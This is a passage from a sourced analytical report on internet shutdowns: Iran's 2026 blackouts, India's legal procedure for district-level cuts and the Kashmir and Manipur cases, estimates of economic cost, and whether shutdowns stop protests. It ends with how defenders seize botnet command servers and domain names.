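The other gap was deliberate. On January 13 Kentik began to see traffic to TIC's own network that rose by day and fell at night, as it does when people are online. Madory thinks it came from approved users whose traffic TIC was relaying. State-aligned news agencies kept posting on Telegram and X throughout, and a government adviser gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. In the first days, the news agencies must have had either other lines or white SIM cards that still worked.

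### The dismissal at Irancell

Iran removed Alireza Rafiei as chief executive of Irancell, one of the largest mobile operators, over the January shutdown. Public reports said he had resisted the order. If so, this would be a rare case of a telecoms executive refusing a national shutdown. Filterwatch's unnamed industry sources dispute the reports, saying that Rafiei disagreed about the technical method but did not object to the shutdown itself.

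Nobody has published documents that would settle the matter, but the measurements show that it made little practical difference. Irancell's traffic collapsed in the same half hour as that of the other big networks. Rafiei probably could not have prevented this, because TIC controlled the gateway and could drop Irancell's foreign traffic without the company's help. An operator's refusal would have mattered more for phone calls and text messages inside Iran, which run on the operator's own equipment.

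The case is therefore poor evidence that a company can slow a shutdown. It does suggest that even limited dissent is punished, since Rafiei seems to have been dismissed over a dispute about methods. Rafiei's replacement, Mohammad Hossein Soleimanian, has close ties to the defence ministry.

### Eighty-seven days

American and Israeli airstrikes began on February 28, and within hours the government cut the internet again. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) dates the main drop to 10:36 a.m. Tehran time and the loss of some remaining traffic to 3:17 p.m. Bomb damage is an unlikely cause, because almost all the IPv4 routes stayed up, as they had in January, and the government itself later announced the restoration.

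Less than 1 percent of normal traffic got through, but even at the start this was more than in January, and it grew over the following weeks. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory 2026) found that after 48 days it was orders of magnitude greater than during January's ten days of near-total shutdown. Mobile operators had begun to sell a limited group of customers "Pro Internet" SIM cards with unfiltered foreign access. A government spokesperson said in March that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further".

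Some people on the allowlist also weakened the block by sharing their connections with others. Traffic fell again on March 15, when the government reportedly cracked down on this sharing. On March 12, service on a major fixed-line operator came back for 40 minutes during a period of unstable routing. Madory guesses that something had briefly removed the block. A filter like this has to keep working throughout the shutdown, whereas a withdrawn route stays withdrawn until someone announces it again.

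These exceptions made the longer shutdown easier for the government to sustain, because each bank, exporter or newspaper that got its own connection back had less reason to press for everyone else's to be restored.

Access began to return on the afternoon of May 26. Zaikova's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* reports that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, counted 2,093 hours of isolation, or 87 days and 5 hours, though many reports say 88 days. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* calls it the longest shutdown any country has recorded. Madory counts a blackout of nearly six months in Libya in 2011 as longer, but Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

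Estimates of the recovery also depended on what was measured. Two days after the return began, OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) put connectivity at 86 percent of its earlier level, using NetBlocks data, and traffic at about 40 percent, using Kentik's. Filterwatch (2026) cites a Kentik figure of about 60 percent for the same day, measured against the period before January 8. NetBlocks was estimating how many devices could connect, while Kentik was estimating how much data they moved. A phone that can open Google Search but not YouTube counts as fully connected but adds very little traffic. Cloudflare (2026) also found that 91.6 percent of web requests on the first day came from Tehran, so the rest of the country had barely returned.

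### Iran's internet in December 2026

The government soon said that it had fully restored access. ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, disputed this in early June in *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), reporting that connections were very slow and many platforms were still restricted. According to Filterwatch's *From Quiet Price Hikes to Official Approval*, data centers in Iran had less access to the global internet about a month after the return than before January 8, and the authorities were attaching conditions to servers' connections, so the allowlist now covered servers as well as people.

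Since then, Iran appears to have had slowdowns and local outages rather than a third national cut in the same year. In August, users in several cities complained that they could hardly open Google or connect to a VPN. One said in Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) that only people with "Internet Pro" could get online, at ten times the cost. APA's *Internet disruptions reported in Tehran* (2026), citing Iranian media, reports that two operators had outages in parts of Tehran in early November.

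The government is also trying to put more of these controls into law. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* describes a draft bill, now before lawmakers, that would intensify censorship and limit access. Critics compare it to an earlier bill that was abandoned after a public outcry. Novak (2026) wrote in *Iran's Internet*, published by an opposition outlet on December 1, that access was still restricted and more expensive than before, and that it supported a lucrative black market in VPNs.

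## Ordering operators to cut one district at a time: India

Iran's government cut off the whole country at its international gateways, but Indian officials usually order operators to stop carrying data in only one district or a few, often for a day or two. In December 2025, authorities in Hanumangarh, a district of Rajasthan, suspended internet service for 25 hours amid protests over an ethanol factory, according to SFLC.in, a legal services nonprofit in Delhi. Indian officials have given hundreds of such orders, and since 2017 they have had a written procedure for issuing them.

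### From the district to the operator

Before 2017, Indian magistrates ordered shutdowns under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power to act against expected danger. The Department of Telecommunications then issued the *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*. In November 2024 it replaced them with the *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, which keep most of the steps.

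Requests often start with local officials. In the state of Bihar, the district magistrate and the police chief send the state government a report explaining why they need a shutdown. Under both sets of rules, the order has to come from the state or national home secretary, the senior civil servant in charge of the home department. If that isn't feasible because of "unavoidable circumstances", an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank can sign the order instead, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

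A police officer of at least superintendent rank then sends the order, on paper or by secure electronic message, to the operator's nodal officer. Every operator must appoint one in each service area to receive and carry out these orders. When the period set in the order ends, the operators restore service automatically.

The 2017 rules set no time limit and did not require officials to publish their orders. The 2024 rules require publication and limit each order to 15 days. An order must also give reasons and name the area and the type of service, and the official must first consider whether any other reasonable means would work. A committee of three senior civil servants reviews the order within five days and can cancel it.

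Most orders cover only data. The telecoms department told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that calls and text messages stay on (*Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact*, 2021). Some orders stop only mobile data, while others cover fixed lines too. Officials can also order operators to slow mobile data, as they did in parts of Jammu and Kashmir in March 2026, when people protested over the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

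Blocking a single service is harder. The department told the committee that a website with a fixed address is easy to block, but cloud-hosted services run from several countries and keep moving between servers. Bihar nevertheless ordered providers on six occasions between 2018 and 2020 to stop messages sent through social networks. Its procedure exempts government networks, banks and railways.

### How many shutdowns

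SFLC.in counted 3 shutdowns in India in 2012, 70 in 2017, 77 in 2022, 96 in 2023 and 60 in 2024. By August 2026, its *Internet Shutdowns Tracker* listed 930 since 2012, about 82 of them since the start of 2025. Access Now counted more in both 2023 (116) and 2024 (84), according to The Tatva's *India had 2nd highest internet shutdowns in 2024*. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) reports 65 for 2025, second only to Myanmar's 95.

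Part of the gap exists because the two groups use different sources and define shutdowns differently. SFLC.in relies on newspapers and reports from users, and it counts cuts to internet access in a particular area. Access Now also uses technical monitoring and a large coalition of local groups, including SFLC.in, and it counts the blocking of individual platforms as a shutdown.

The two groups may also divide events differently. SFLC.in counts an order once even if it covers several districts, but it can count one continuous outage several times. Its tracker lists the same three districts of West Bengal in separate rows for April 11 and April 13, 2025. Repeat counting probably inflates the figures for Jammu and Kashmir, which accounts for 447 of the tracker's entries, including 116 in 2020, when the territory had restrictions all year.

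Both counts surely miss some shutdowns. A request under India's freedom of information law revealed 21 shutdowns in Rajasthan that the press had never reported, according to Scroll.in's *Rajasthan suffered 21 unreported internet shutdowns between August 2017 and May*. The counts can't be checked against an official total, because neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry keeps a record of the states' orders.

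Total hours are a better guide to how much people lost than the number of shutdowns. SFLC.in's *Let The Net Work 2.0* (2025) reports 6,841 hours in 2023, an average of about 71 per shutdown, and 3,381 hours in 2024, an average of about 56. In 2024 the state of Haryana had the most shutdowns, 12, but Manipur's 11 lasted almost twice as long in total.

### Kashmir, August 2019 to February 2021

On August 4, 2019, the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley. The next day the Indian government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, the state that included the valley. Because the cut came first, it was a precaution rather than a response to protests.

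Landlines and some mobile service came back first. In *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), the Supreme Court later listed the orders that gradually restored internet access. The table combines the main orders with SFLC.in's dates for the beginning and end of the shutdown.

| From | Mobile internet | Fixed-line internet | Sites people could open |
|---|---|---|---|
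| August 4, 2019 | None | None | None |
| January 14, 2020 | 2G in five districts around Jammu, outside the valley | Hospitals and other essential institutions | Allowlist |
| January 24, 2020 | 2G in every district, for verified customers | Registered devices | Allowlist; 329 sites by January 31, 1,674 by February 24 |
| March 4, 2020 | 2G | Registered devices | All |
| February 6, 2021 | 4G throughout the territory | Open | All |

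2G is an old mobile standard, far too slow for most video. The government chose it to limit the flow of information to militants and their supporters. Until March 2020 the government also banned social media and VPNs, so for about seven weeks Kashmiris with a connection could open only sites that officials had approved. Iran's government introduced a similar system for foreign services six years later.

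The authorities shut everything down in one evening, but reopening it selectively took much longer. Institutions needed firewalls, operators had to verify the identity of prepaid customers, and officials had to list permitted sites. Once mobile data was back, the authorities could easily cut it again. In January 2020 they restored 2G and withdrew it the same day because of security concerns about Republic Day, a national holiday.

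Two districts, Ganderbal and Udhampur, got 4G back before the rest of the territory. SFLC.in counts 552 days from the blackout of August 2019 to the general return of 4G and calls the whole period a shutdown, though for the last eleven months people could open any website at slow speeds.

### What the Supreme Court required

Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish her paper's Srinagar edition after the blackout began, and she sued. In October 2019 the government's lawyer claimed a privilege to withhold the shutdown orders from the petitioners, who had not been allowed to read the orders they were challenging.

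The Supreme Court ruled on the cut in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on January 10, 2020, more than five months after it began. It held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, but did not decide whether there is a right to internet access itself. It also required governments to publish every shutdown order so that people could challenge it in court. Governments could not suspend the internet indefinitely, and each cut had to be proportionate, which meant considering less intrusive measures first. Review committees had to reexamine continuing shutdowns every seven working days.

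The court told the authorities to review their orders at once and to consider allowing online access to hospital services, government websites and limited banking, but it did not order the government to reconnect Kashmir. The first partial reopening followed four days later, so the ruling very likely had some effect.

The court was more cautious that May, when petitioners asked for 4G to be restored during the pandemic. It observed that the orders covered the entire territory and gave no reasons for restricting every district. But it cited militancy in the region and left the decision to a special committee chaired by the national home secretary, who can also order shutdowns under the rules. 4G returned across the territory nine months later.

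### Whether governments complied

Compliance has been poor. In the first months after the ruling, Jammu and Kashmir published all 93 of its orders on a government website, but many states did not publish theirs. Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, found that most of the state governments responsible for 428 shutdowns since 2020 were still not publishing their orders. Some states kept using section 144, according to Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India*.

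The reviews have often been a formality. Rajasthan admitted that its committee never met and simply confirmed orders by circulating them among its members, as the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reports in *Revealed*. One district of that state, Udaipur, had 26 shutdown orders after the ruling, according to *26 Internet Shutdown Orders in Udaipur since Anuradha Bhasin!*

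The Kashmir case returned to court in January 2024 because the government had not published its review orders. Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panel's orders on J&K internet curbs* (2024) quotes the judges as saying such orders are "not meant to be put in the cupboard".

The ruling changed the law. In November 2020 the government added the 15-day limit and the duty to publish, and the 2024 rules include both. The parliamentary committee also wanted retired judges and members of the public on the review committees, but under the 2024 rules the members are still the same three kinds of civil servant. The committees must record their findings, but the rules don't require them to publish them.

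### Manipur in 2023

The 15-day limit applies to each order, and officials can issue another when one runs out. Manipur, a north-eastern state, kept issuing new orders for most of 2023. Its government cut the internet in two districts in late April and extended the shutdown statewide on May 3, after violence broke out between communities. Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025) counts 212 days of shutdown under 44 orders, or about one every five days. The Wire gives a lower figure of 4,374 hours, or about 182 days.

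In July the state's High Court ordered the government to restore broadband with safeguards and to start putting approved mobile numbers on an allowlist. SFLC.in estimates that less than 4 percent of the population had broadband, so restoring it still left almost everyone offline. Mobile data came back on September 23, but the government cut it again three days later. The state did not lift the shutdown in areas without violence until December, when it also promised to limit future cuts to places directly affected.

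### What changes when shutdowns are routine

Indian law already specifies who may order a shutdown, who receives the order and what it must contain. An operator has little reason to argue, because its licence lets the government suspend its operations in the public interest. This lets officials do much of the work in advance and reuse it for every later shutdown. Egypt's officials also prepared for their shutdown, but they still had to phone each company and put pressure on Vodafone.

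Operators seem to cut service soon after an order, judging by how officials use shutdowns, though the trackers don't record the delay. Rajasthan has cut the internet to stop cheating in exams, which would be pointless if operators took a day to respond. In December 2025 officials in Malkangiri, a district of Odisha, extended one shutdown a day at a time.

The emergency procedure has also become routine in at least one place. In 76 of Jammu and Kashmir's 93 orders, the home secretary confirmed what a more junior officer had already ordered. The 24-hour rule, meant for exceptional cases, allowed officials there to cut service first and get approval afterwards.

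The home department that orders a shutdown doesn't pay for the operators' losses, which their trade association put at 24.5 million rupees an hour in each affected service area. Neither ministry had studied whether shutdowns achieve their aims. A home ministry official told the parliamentary committee that shutdowns happen in "the rarest of rare cases", but there had already been hundreds. The committee concluded that governments were using them for routine policing and even administrative purposes.

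Shutdowns can become less common even when they are easy to order. Access Now's count for India has fallen for two years in a row, and SFLC.in's figure for Jammu and Kashmir fell from 116 in 2020 to 2 in 2024, before rising to 11 in 2025. An easy procedure removes some of the reasons not to order a shutdown, but officials still have to want one.

It also encourages them to cut off more than they need to. A district is a convenient unit because it has its own magistrate and police chief, but a riot may affect only a few of its streets. Kashmir's orders covered the whole territory without explaining why, and Manipur took seven months to exempt its peaceful areas. Officials can be more selective under the same rules, as they were in Bihar, which at times blocked only social networks and kept its full shutdowns within single districts for no more than five days.

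Local cuts are also easier to escape than national ones. When an order covers only mobile data, anyone with a fixed line stays online, and when it covers only one district, people can get a signal by crossing the district border. Nobody seems to have counted how many Indians use either workaround. In Manipur, few people had a fixed line to switch to, and crossing into the next district didn't help because the shutdown covered the whole state.

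## What shutdowns damage and whether they work

The cost of internet shutdowns in India falls on people other than the officials who order them. Economists' estimates of that cost for the same day of shutdown can differ more than a hundredfold.

### The basic formula

West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, set out the most common method for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In its simplest form it is:

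loss = GDP per day × digital share of GDP × days × share of users cut off

The digital share is the part of the economy that comes from internet-related spending and investment. For a local shutdown, West multiplies the estimate by the share of the population living in the affected area, and for a mobile shutdown, by the share of people with mobile subscriptions.

*The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) provides figures for estimating the loss from the country's 87-day shutdown in 2026. The International Monetary Fund put Iran's GDP at $371.2 billion a year, or $1,017 million a day. A deputy communications minister put the digital share at about 4 percent, or about $41 million a day. If the shutdown cut off 99 percent of users, in line with the drop in traffic, the loss was about $3.5 billion.

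West also adds knock-on losses, using a 2009 estimate that every internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere. That would multiply Iran's total by 2.54, to $8.9 billion. The result also depends heavily on the digital share, which Iran International puts at 5 to 6 percent. That range would raise the direct loss to between $51 million and $61 million a day.

The formula overstates losses by treating all digital output as lost, although some domestic services keep running and some customers buy later. It also leaves out lost tax revenue, damage to investors' confidence and, without the multiplier, losses to every factory or importer that uses the internet but isn't part of the digital economy. These omissions understate the losses, and there's no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

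The deputy minister said that the digital share of Iran's economy had fallen from 4.72 percent, and Factnameh suspects that shutdowns were partly responsible. If so, each shutdown leaves a smaller digital economy for the next one to disrupt, so the next one appears to do less economic damage.

### Two calculators

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* is an online calculator that applies West's formula and a similar one developed for Africa. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates", and the last data update it lists is from November 2021. News reports often quote such figures as if they were separate findings. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* (Conduit, 2026) cites NetBlocks for a loss of more than $37 million a day, while an analyst gave Fox News a figure of $37.4 million, which probably came from the same calculator.

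*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) describes the original model for the Internet Society's NetLoss calculator. The model compares economic data from 92 countries. Countries with shutdowns were much poorer to begin with, with GDP per person of about $7,500 against $23,300 in the others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore first predicted shutdowns from factors that supposedly affect the economy only through shutdowns, such as elections and a government's technical ability to cut access. They then tested whether the predicted shutdowns were associated with lower GDP.

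The method depends on that assumption, which is doubtful. A government with the power to switch off every network may also manage its economy differently. The calculator's current version uses previous shutdowns as one of its predictors (Internet Society, 2025), but if shutdowns harm the economy, a previous shutdown may have harmed it directly.

The results for India are also inconsistent. In their main text, Tagat and colleagues estimate that one day offline would cost India $67.9 million, and they point out that the NetBlocks figure, $1,431 million, is 21 times as high. But in their appendix, they put the cost of an extra day at $8,025 million. Most of the gap between their two estimates looks like a confusion of units. In the main text, they give the effect of an extra day as 0.003 percentage points of GDP, but in the appendix they multiply GDP by 0.003, which is a hundred times as much.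 Since 0.003 of a year is slightly more than a day, the appendix calculation implies that internet users produce nothing while offline.

The Internet Society's worked example, by contrast, puts the cost of a ten-day total shutdown in India at only $83 million, or about 0.03 percent of what the country produces in that time. The estimate is so low partly because the formula multiplies the loss by 35 percent, the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional rather than blocks on particular services. That share should not affect the cost of a single shutdown.

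Tagat and colleagues warn that they found correlations rather than causes. The link between shutdowns and GDP was no longer statistically significant when they added data on the COVID pandemic.

### Egypt, Iran and India compared

The OECD's estimate of $90 million, or $18 million a day, is the usual figure for the cost of Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reported it while the protests were still going on. Taylor Reynolds, one of the two economists behind the estimate, explains in Brookings' *From Arab Spring to Cheating Students in India* (2016) that his team was already reviewing Egypt's telecoms sector and had the government's data. They worked quickly and counted only the revenue that telecom and internet companies lost.

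*The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services* (Werthein, 2011) reproduces the OECD's statement, which lists tourism, online shopping and call centres among the losses left out of its estimate. Egyptian outsourcing firms alone earned about $3 million per working day from foreign customers. Reynolds recalled that Vodafone in New Zealand sent about a third of its customer service calls to Egypt, so people in New Zealand couldn't get through either.

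The $90 million therefore underestimates the total damage, but the rest is hard to separate from the effects of the revolution. *Political and Economic Implications of Authoritarian Control of the Internet* (Arnaudo, Alva and colleagues, 2013) reports that Egypt's main share index had already lost about a sixth of its value by January 27, hours before the shutdown.

The best-known figure for Iran is from the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, who said on January 26, 2026 that the shutdown was costing 50 trillion rials a day. The dollar value depends on the exchange rate. IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* puts it at $34.5 million, and Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, at about $50 million. Factnameh gets $38 million at the official rate and about $32 million at the market rate. The often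 quoted $35.7 million falls between Factnameh's two figures.

It's also unclear what the minister was counting. News reports describe the 50 trillion rials as the loss to the whole economy. Factnameh says the figure covered the digital economy and its side effects, and that the minister put the loss to the digital core at a tenth of that. Factnameh presents the larger figure as confirmation of its own estimate of $41 million, but that estimate leaves out side effects, so the match may be a coincidence. An official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated $30 million to $40 million in direct losses and twice that in total. The head of the country's computer engineers' organisation put the loss at more than $20 million, according to Bernama's *Iran's Internet Shutdown Causes Daily Losses Of Over US$20 Million* (2026).

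| Shutdown | Estimated loss per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | $18 million | OECD: telecom and internet revenue only |
| Iran, January 2026 | $32 million to $50 million | Minister's figure in rials; method unpublished |
| Iran, 2026 | $41 million | Factnameh: 4 percent of daily GDP |
| India, July 2015 to June 2016 | $14 million on average | West: $968 million over about 71 days of mostly local cuts |
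| All of India, hypothetical | $1,431 million | NetBlocks |
| All of India, hypothetical | $68 million or $8,025 million | Tagat and colleagues, main text and appendix |
| All of India, hypothetical | $8 million | Internet Society, 2025 example |

The Iranian estimates are probably right to within a factor of a few, if only because the digital economy isn't large enough for the direct loss to be much higher. The Indian estimates differ even in their order of magnitude. The figures in the table aren't comparable across countries because they measure different things.

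### Cash machines, pharmacies and ambulances

GDP is also a poor measure of what a shutdown does to people. When Uganda cut off mobile banking for four days around its 2016 election, West's method gave a total loss of about $2 million. Deji Olukotun of Access Now told the Brookings panel that as much as $23 million a day moved over the mobile banking network. Most of that money was stuck rather than lost, but people need access to their money to buy food and medicine.

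Esfandiari and Payande, in *The Sovereignty Paradox*, give the most detailed account of the harm from Iran's January 2026 shutdown, though they name few sources for it. They report that cash machines and card readers failed across the country. Pharmacies couldn't verify prescriptions, and hospitals lost access to records stored online. Doctors couldn't consult clinical databases, and patients who relied on remote appointments lost them. Importers paid penalties because they couldn't send instructions abroad, and supply chains were still disrupted after the connection came back.

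The harm to people who needed an ambulance is harder to document. Iran's January shutdown also cut off most phone calls, so many emergency calls must have failed. Newspapers and websites resorted to publishing emergency phone numbers. There seems to be no public count of the failed calls or the resulting deaths, and the authorities who could produce one have little reason to. Indian orders usually leave voice calls working, which should avoid most of this harm. Pakistan was less careful in March 2015, when it switched off mobile service within five kilometres of a military parade near Islamabad. West notes that this area included a major hospital and an airport.

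### Why essential services fail anyway

Governments usually try to spare some services. Iran's domestic network was meant to do this, but banks sent one-time passwords by text message, so when text messages stopped, customers couldn't log in even if the bank's servers were running. Esfandiari and Payande add that the password systems relied on message gateways abroad. To keep a bank working, officials have to spare everything it depends on, and they often learn what that is only after the shutdown.

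Egypt's exemption for the provider Noor also achieved less than it seemed to. Arnaudo and colleagues point out that the stock exchange, the supposed reason for the exemption, closed before the shutdown began and didn't reopen until March 23. The banks stayed shut until February 6. Arnaudo and colleagues suspect that President Mubarak's family wanted a working connection to move its own money, but have no direct evidence of transfers. Some businesses that still had a connection removed the passwords from their wireless networks so the public could get online. eWeek's *Egyptian Internet Shutdown Batters Economy, Fails to Quell Protests* suggests this may be why the government cut off Noor as well.

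Iran's later "Pro Internet" scheme was more deliberate. Business groups and senior officials planned it after the January shutdown to give companies stable access during the next one. In April the Chamber of Commerce said it would invite 91,000 holders of its commercial cards to register. The communications minister had said that about 10 million people worked directly or indirectly in the digital economy. Even if each cardholder employed ten people, the scheme would have covered only about 9 percent of those workers. A shop with an approved connection also can't sell much on Instagram if its customers are offline, and Conduit cites an estimate that 83 percent of Iran's online businesses sell through social media.

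### Do shutdowns stop protests?

Governments say they cut access to prevent violence. When India shut down mobile internet around the city of Rohtak in February 2016, police said they wanted to stop rumours that could worsen the situation. Iran's government called its January shutdown a proportionate security measure. These arguments have some basis, since rumours can spread much faster than police can correct them. But the Indian ministries responsible had never studied whether shutdowns work, and Iran has published nothing that would let anyone check whether its own did.

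*Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2014) argues that Egypt's shutdown made the protests spread. People who could no longer follow events from home had to go outside to find out what was happening, and without central communication channels they gathered in more places. The paper supports this with a mathematical model of how people decide to join a protest and a statistical comparison of how dispersed the protests were before and after the shutdown.

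Egypt's internet shutdown clearly failed to save Mubarak's government, but it is hard to prove that the shutdown helped bring the government down. It began just after midnight on a Friday, the start of the Egyptian weekend, and activists had already called for their largest protest yet that day, so protests would probably have grown and spread anyway. Nearly all of Egypt lost access at once, leaving no similar part of the country online for comparison.

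India offers better comparisons, because officials there cut off some areas while leaving others connected. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) compared daily records of protests and shutdowns across Indian states in 2016. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, so people who can't communicate are more likely to riot.

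Officials may, however, cut access where they already expect violence. Tagat and colleagues found that shutdowns were slightly more likely where there had been riots, although the statistical evidence was weak. Shutdowns also make it harder for reporters to hear about small peaceful gatherings, while riots are likely to be noticed anyway. Both problems would make shutdowns look more harmful than they are. Rydzak's study is still evidence against the official argument, because if shutdowns reliably calmed people, there should be less violence.

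Shutdowns may have aims besides stopping protests. *Pulling the Plug* (Gohdes, 2015) found that government forces in the Syrian civil war killed significantly more people during nationwide internet outages. This suggests that the government timed the outages to coincide with its offensives, though it doesn't show that the outages caused the deaths. By the sixth day of Iran's January shutdown, the government itself put the number killed at 2,000 or more. If the protests weakened after that, fear of being shot could easily explain it. The shutdown may have mattered more for hiding the killings, and it partly succeeded at that, since very little video got out.

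Reynolds told the Brookings panel that shutdowns don't work because people find ways around them. That is true of blocked websites, which anyone with a VPN can reach. The argument is weaker for Iran's 2026 shutdowns, which almost nobody could get around. Shutdowns to stop exam cheating may also work well enough, since they last only a few hours and a student has to receive the answers before the exam ends.

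### How long a government can keep it up

In January 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Conduit and Prakash, 2026) predicted that the cost would force Iran's government to restore access. The prediction had good grounds. During the 2022 protests, the head of the mobile operator RighTel had publicly demanded compensation for the shutdowns and warned that the company might have to leave the market. Other operators wrote similar letters in private. Because these companies had cooperated with the government, it could not easily dismiss them as opponents.

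The January shutdown seemed to confirm the forecasts. A government spokeswoman had indicated foreign services would stay off until the Persian new year on March 20, but foreign access began to return widely on January 27. A month later the government cut foreign access again, this time for 87 days, at a similar estimated cost per day. The country was by then at war, which probably made the government willing to accept larger losses. The exceptions for businesses, which officials had planned because of January's losses, also reduced the pressure to reconnect everyone else.

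Cost therefore seems to limit how complete a long shutdown is more than how long it lasts. In January, Iran's government restored domestic services well before most foreign ones, and Filterwatch attributes the early return of banking and ride-hailing to fear of economic collapse. A government also needs the network to govern. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Erdoğan, who had blocked social media the year before, called on his supporters by internet video call to take to the streets.

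Iran's government might cut the electricity if it could no longer cut the internet. On September 30, 2026, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said the state would have to do this in a crisis if Starlink spread widely. Accounts of his remark come from posts on X collected in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). A nationwide power cut would also stop the domestic banks and shops that the government has tried to keep running, so it could hardly last 87 days.

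## Seizing a botnet's servers and domain names

Most of a botnet's infected computers are usually abroad, so no government can order all of them offline. But if the botnet is centrally run, defenders can take over its command servers and domain names, which can cut hundreds of thousands of computers off from the operator without physical access to them.

### How a takedown works

Investigators start by mapping the command servers. They can run the malware on their own computer and record what it contacts, but this may reveal only the outermost servers. FBI agent Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, describes three layers behind Emotet, a botnet that spread other criminals' malware. Each infected computer carried a list of dozens of first-layer servers and tried them about every 15 minutes. These servers, mostly web servers the criminals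 had hacked, only passed encrypted messages along. The criminals rented the second and third layers and kept their control panels on the third. Seizing only the first layer would have achieved little, because the criminals could have hacked more websites to replace it.

Defenders then need legal authority in each country where they plan to act. Microsoft has often obtained it in the United States through civil lawsuits, and had disrupted seven botnets by late 2013, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). The court papers usually stay sealed until the seizure, so the operators get no warning. The Emotet takedown took much longer to prepare, with a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021).

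The seizures have to happen at almost the same time, because an operator with one working server can use it to send the bots a new list of addresses. Police take the servers, and the registries or registrars (companies that sell domain names) redirect the names to a sinkhole. Defenders did this in 2009 to Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers. The operators got some of their names back by bribing a registrar.

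A sinkhole records the address of every machine that contacts it and gives the bots no orders. Defenders pass these addresses to internet providers and national response teams, who are supposed to tell the owners. Someone has to keep control of the botnet's domain names while this happens. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domain names that the Srizbi spam botnet would use next. It couldn't afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the operators regained control of the botnet.

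### The names that takedowns missed

Botnet operators often own more domain names than investigators know about. In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues measured what three of Microsoft's takedowns had missed. Domain names cost less than servers, so criminals tend to point many names at the same server. Using a record of DNS lookups by customers of a large North American internet provider, the researchers found the servers that Microsoft's targeted names had led to in the previous week, then collected every other name that had led to those servers.

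The researchers excluded the 10,000 most popular websites, then looked for names that known malware had contacted and for names with a bad reputation score. Since bots look up their command servers constantly, the number of lookups gives a rough idea of how many infected computers depend on a name. Each figure in the table is a group's typical daily lookups divided by those of the names Microsoft had seized. A figure well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed a lot.

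| Takedown | Names contacted by known malware | Names with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| A Zeus botnet, March 2012 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The third case went worst. To fight a botnet called Nitol, Microsoft took over all of 3322.org, a domain under which anyone could set up a name. It redirected the names it considered malicious to a sinkhole and kept answering lookups for the rest. But the same criminal servers also had names under other domains, and the sinkhole received only about 7 percent of the lookups of malware-linked names. Some of the names that Microsoft continued to serve were probably malicious too, and they now had a more reliable DNS service.

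The second column probably overstates what the takedowns missed, because unrelated criminals can share a server. For instance, a spike in the Kelihos data came from a malicious domain name that the researchers could not tie to Kelihos. The data also come from a single provider, so they may miss domain names that bots in other regions used often.

By the stricter measure in the first column, the Kelihos takedown was nearly complete, yet new versions of the malware soon appeared. Nadji and colleagues examined 168 samples from before the takedown and found that the bots could fall back on peer-to-peer communication. Companies later used sinkholes to take over a successor, Kelihos.B. Dark Reading reports that a strikingly similar botnet replaced it in less than a day, and that security firms disagreed over whether the operators had built a new network or recovered the old one.

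Most botnets were easier to disable. Nadji and colleagues also tested the malware of 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They ran each sample while faking the loss of its command servers, then ran it again for twice as long. If the longer run produced many more new domain names or IP addresses, the malware was probably generating names or searching for other bots. They found that 25 botnets had no backup way to reach a command server and 17 had only a fixed list of extra domain names. Defenders could probably disable all 42 through domain names alone. Of the other three, two generated new names and one was peer-to-peer.

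This is encouraging, but it describes botnets that nobody had yet tried to take down. An operator who has lost one botnet has good reason to build a backup into the next.

### A new list of names every day

Conficker, the worm that kept sending out packets from Egypt during the 2011 shutdown, is the best-documented example of a botnet that generated its own domain names. It appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a recent security update. The worm fed the date into a formula that produced a list of random-looking domain names, so every infected computer got the same list on the same day. The operators could run the formula too, register one of the names in advance and put a command server there, so seizing that name would have delayed them by at most a day.

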